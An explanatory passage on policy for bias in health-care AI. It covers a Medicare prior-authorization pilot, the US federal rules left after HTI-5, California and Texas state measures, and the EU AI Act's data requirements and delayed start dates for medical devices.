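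Checking what a tool does can produce evidence much faster than disclosure. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised that to 84%, which means clinicians approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. Within three months, the federal agency running the pilot sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors. The public learned of those demands only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. These results don't show whether the AI treated some groups worse than others, but the same records could show this if they included patients' race, sex and age.

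### The remaining US rules

HTI-5 was published on October 28, 2026, and its main provisions take effect on December 28, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Until then, the model-card requirement remains in the regulations.

The FDA will still review AI that counts as a medical device, including software that analyzes X-rays and other medical images. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that developers describe their training data, test performance in different groups, and consider using a model card. Guidance isn't binding, though, and many of the FDA's public summaries still don't report patients' race or results by group. Federal law also excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device if it doesn't analyze images and lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. Nonalgorithmic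 notes that many tools inside health-record software fall outside FDA review. For those tools, the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal protection left.

That rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits health care providers from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. Providers must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision tools use inputs that measure these characteristics, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. Mondaq's *Healthcare Regulatory Check Up Newsletter* reported in October 2025 that courts had invalidated some rules under Section 1557. The ruling that month concerned gender identity, and Nonalgorithmic still treated the decision-tool rule as in force in November 2026.

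The nondiscrimination rule made hospitals responsible for knowing which tools used race or sex, and the model cards made developers tell them. Bonta argues that hospitals will find it much harder to comply without the cards. Asking about inputs isn't enough to find every biased tool, however. The care-management algorithm did not use race, so a hospital that looked only for racial inputs would have missed its bias. The broader ban on discrimination could still apply, but someone would first have to notice the disparity.

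State laws fill some of the gaps. In a 2025 advisory, Bonta listed uses of AI that could violate existing California law. One is using past insurance claims to decide who gets care in a way that denies services to groups with a history of poor access. This closely resembles the care-management case. Another is using software to predict which patients will miss appointments, then double-booking those patients' slots. The University of California, San Francisco, found that a tool used this way double-booked marginalized patients more often than others.

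States can also act against false disclosures. In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with a health care AI developer accused of making false claims about its products. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. These summaries could provide information about the undisclosed data used to train large language models, but they don't have to include the number of people from each patient group.

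Hospitals can also use their contracts to demand the 31 facts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for them again whenever the developer updates the model. A large health system may have enough bargaining power to get them. A small rural hospital probably has less, and if it also has a low operating margin, it is less likely to test the tool itself. Ending the federal requirement could therefore matter most for patients at hospitals with the fewest other ways to find bias.

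### The EU AI Act

The European Union took a stricter approach in its 2024 AI Act. The Act classifies AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs approval from an independent assessment body, as most diagnostic software does.

Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to do more than describe their data. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the system is for, and as free of errors as possible. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive information such as ethnicity to do this. This could help with one of the most basic obstacles to testing subgroups, that nobody recorded who belonged to them.

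The Act requires developers to prepare technical documentation on the training data and tests for assessors and regulators. Hospitals receive instructions that explain the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for specific groups and relevant information about the training data. Developers have some room under "where appropriate" to omit the results that a hospital would most want.

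An assessor who reads the full documentation could catch problems that a busy hospital would miss. But US certifiers approved all 35 developers in the HTI-1 study even though the reports were often incomplete, so the benefit depends on how carefully assessors check the contents.

The Act originally set August 2, 2027 as the start date for these duties in medical devices. Under a revision the European Commission proposed in November 2025, the date becomes August 2, 2028. A separate proposal from December 2025 would remove medical devices from the direct scope of most high-risk duties and let the Commission add requirements through medical device rules. With either start date, the duties don't apply to medical devices in December 2026, so Europe can't yet provide evidence of whether they reduce harm.
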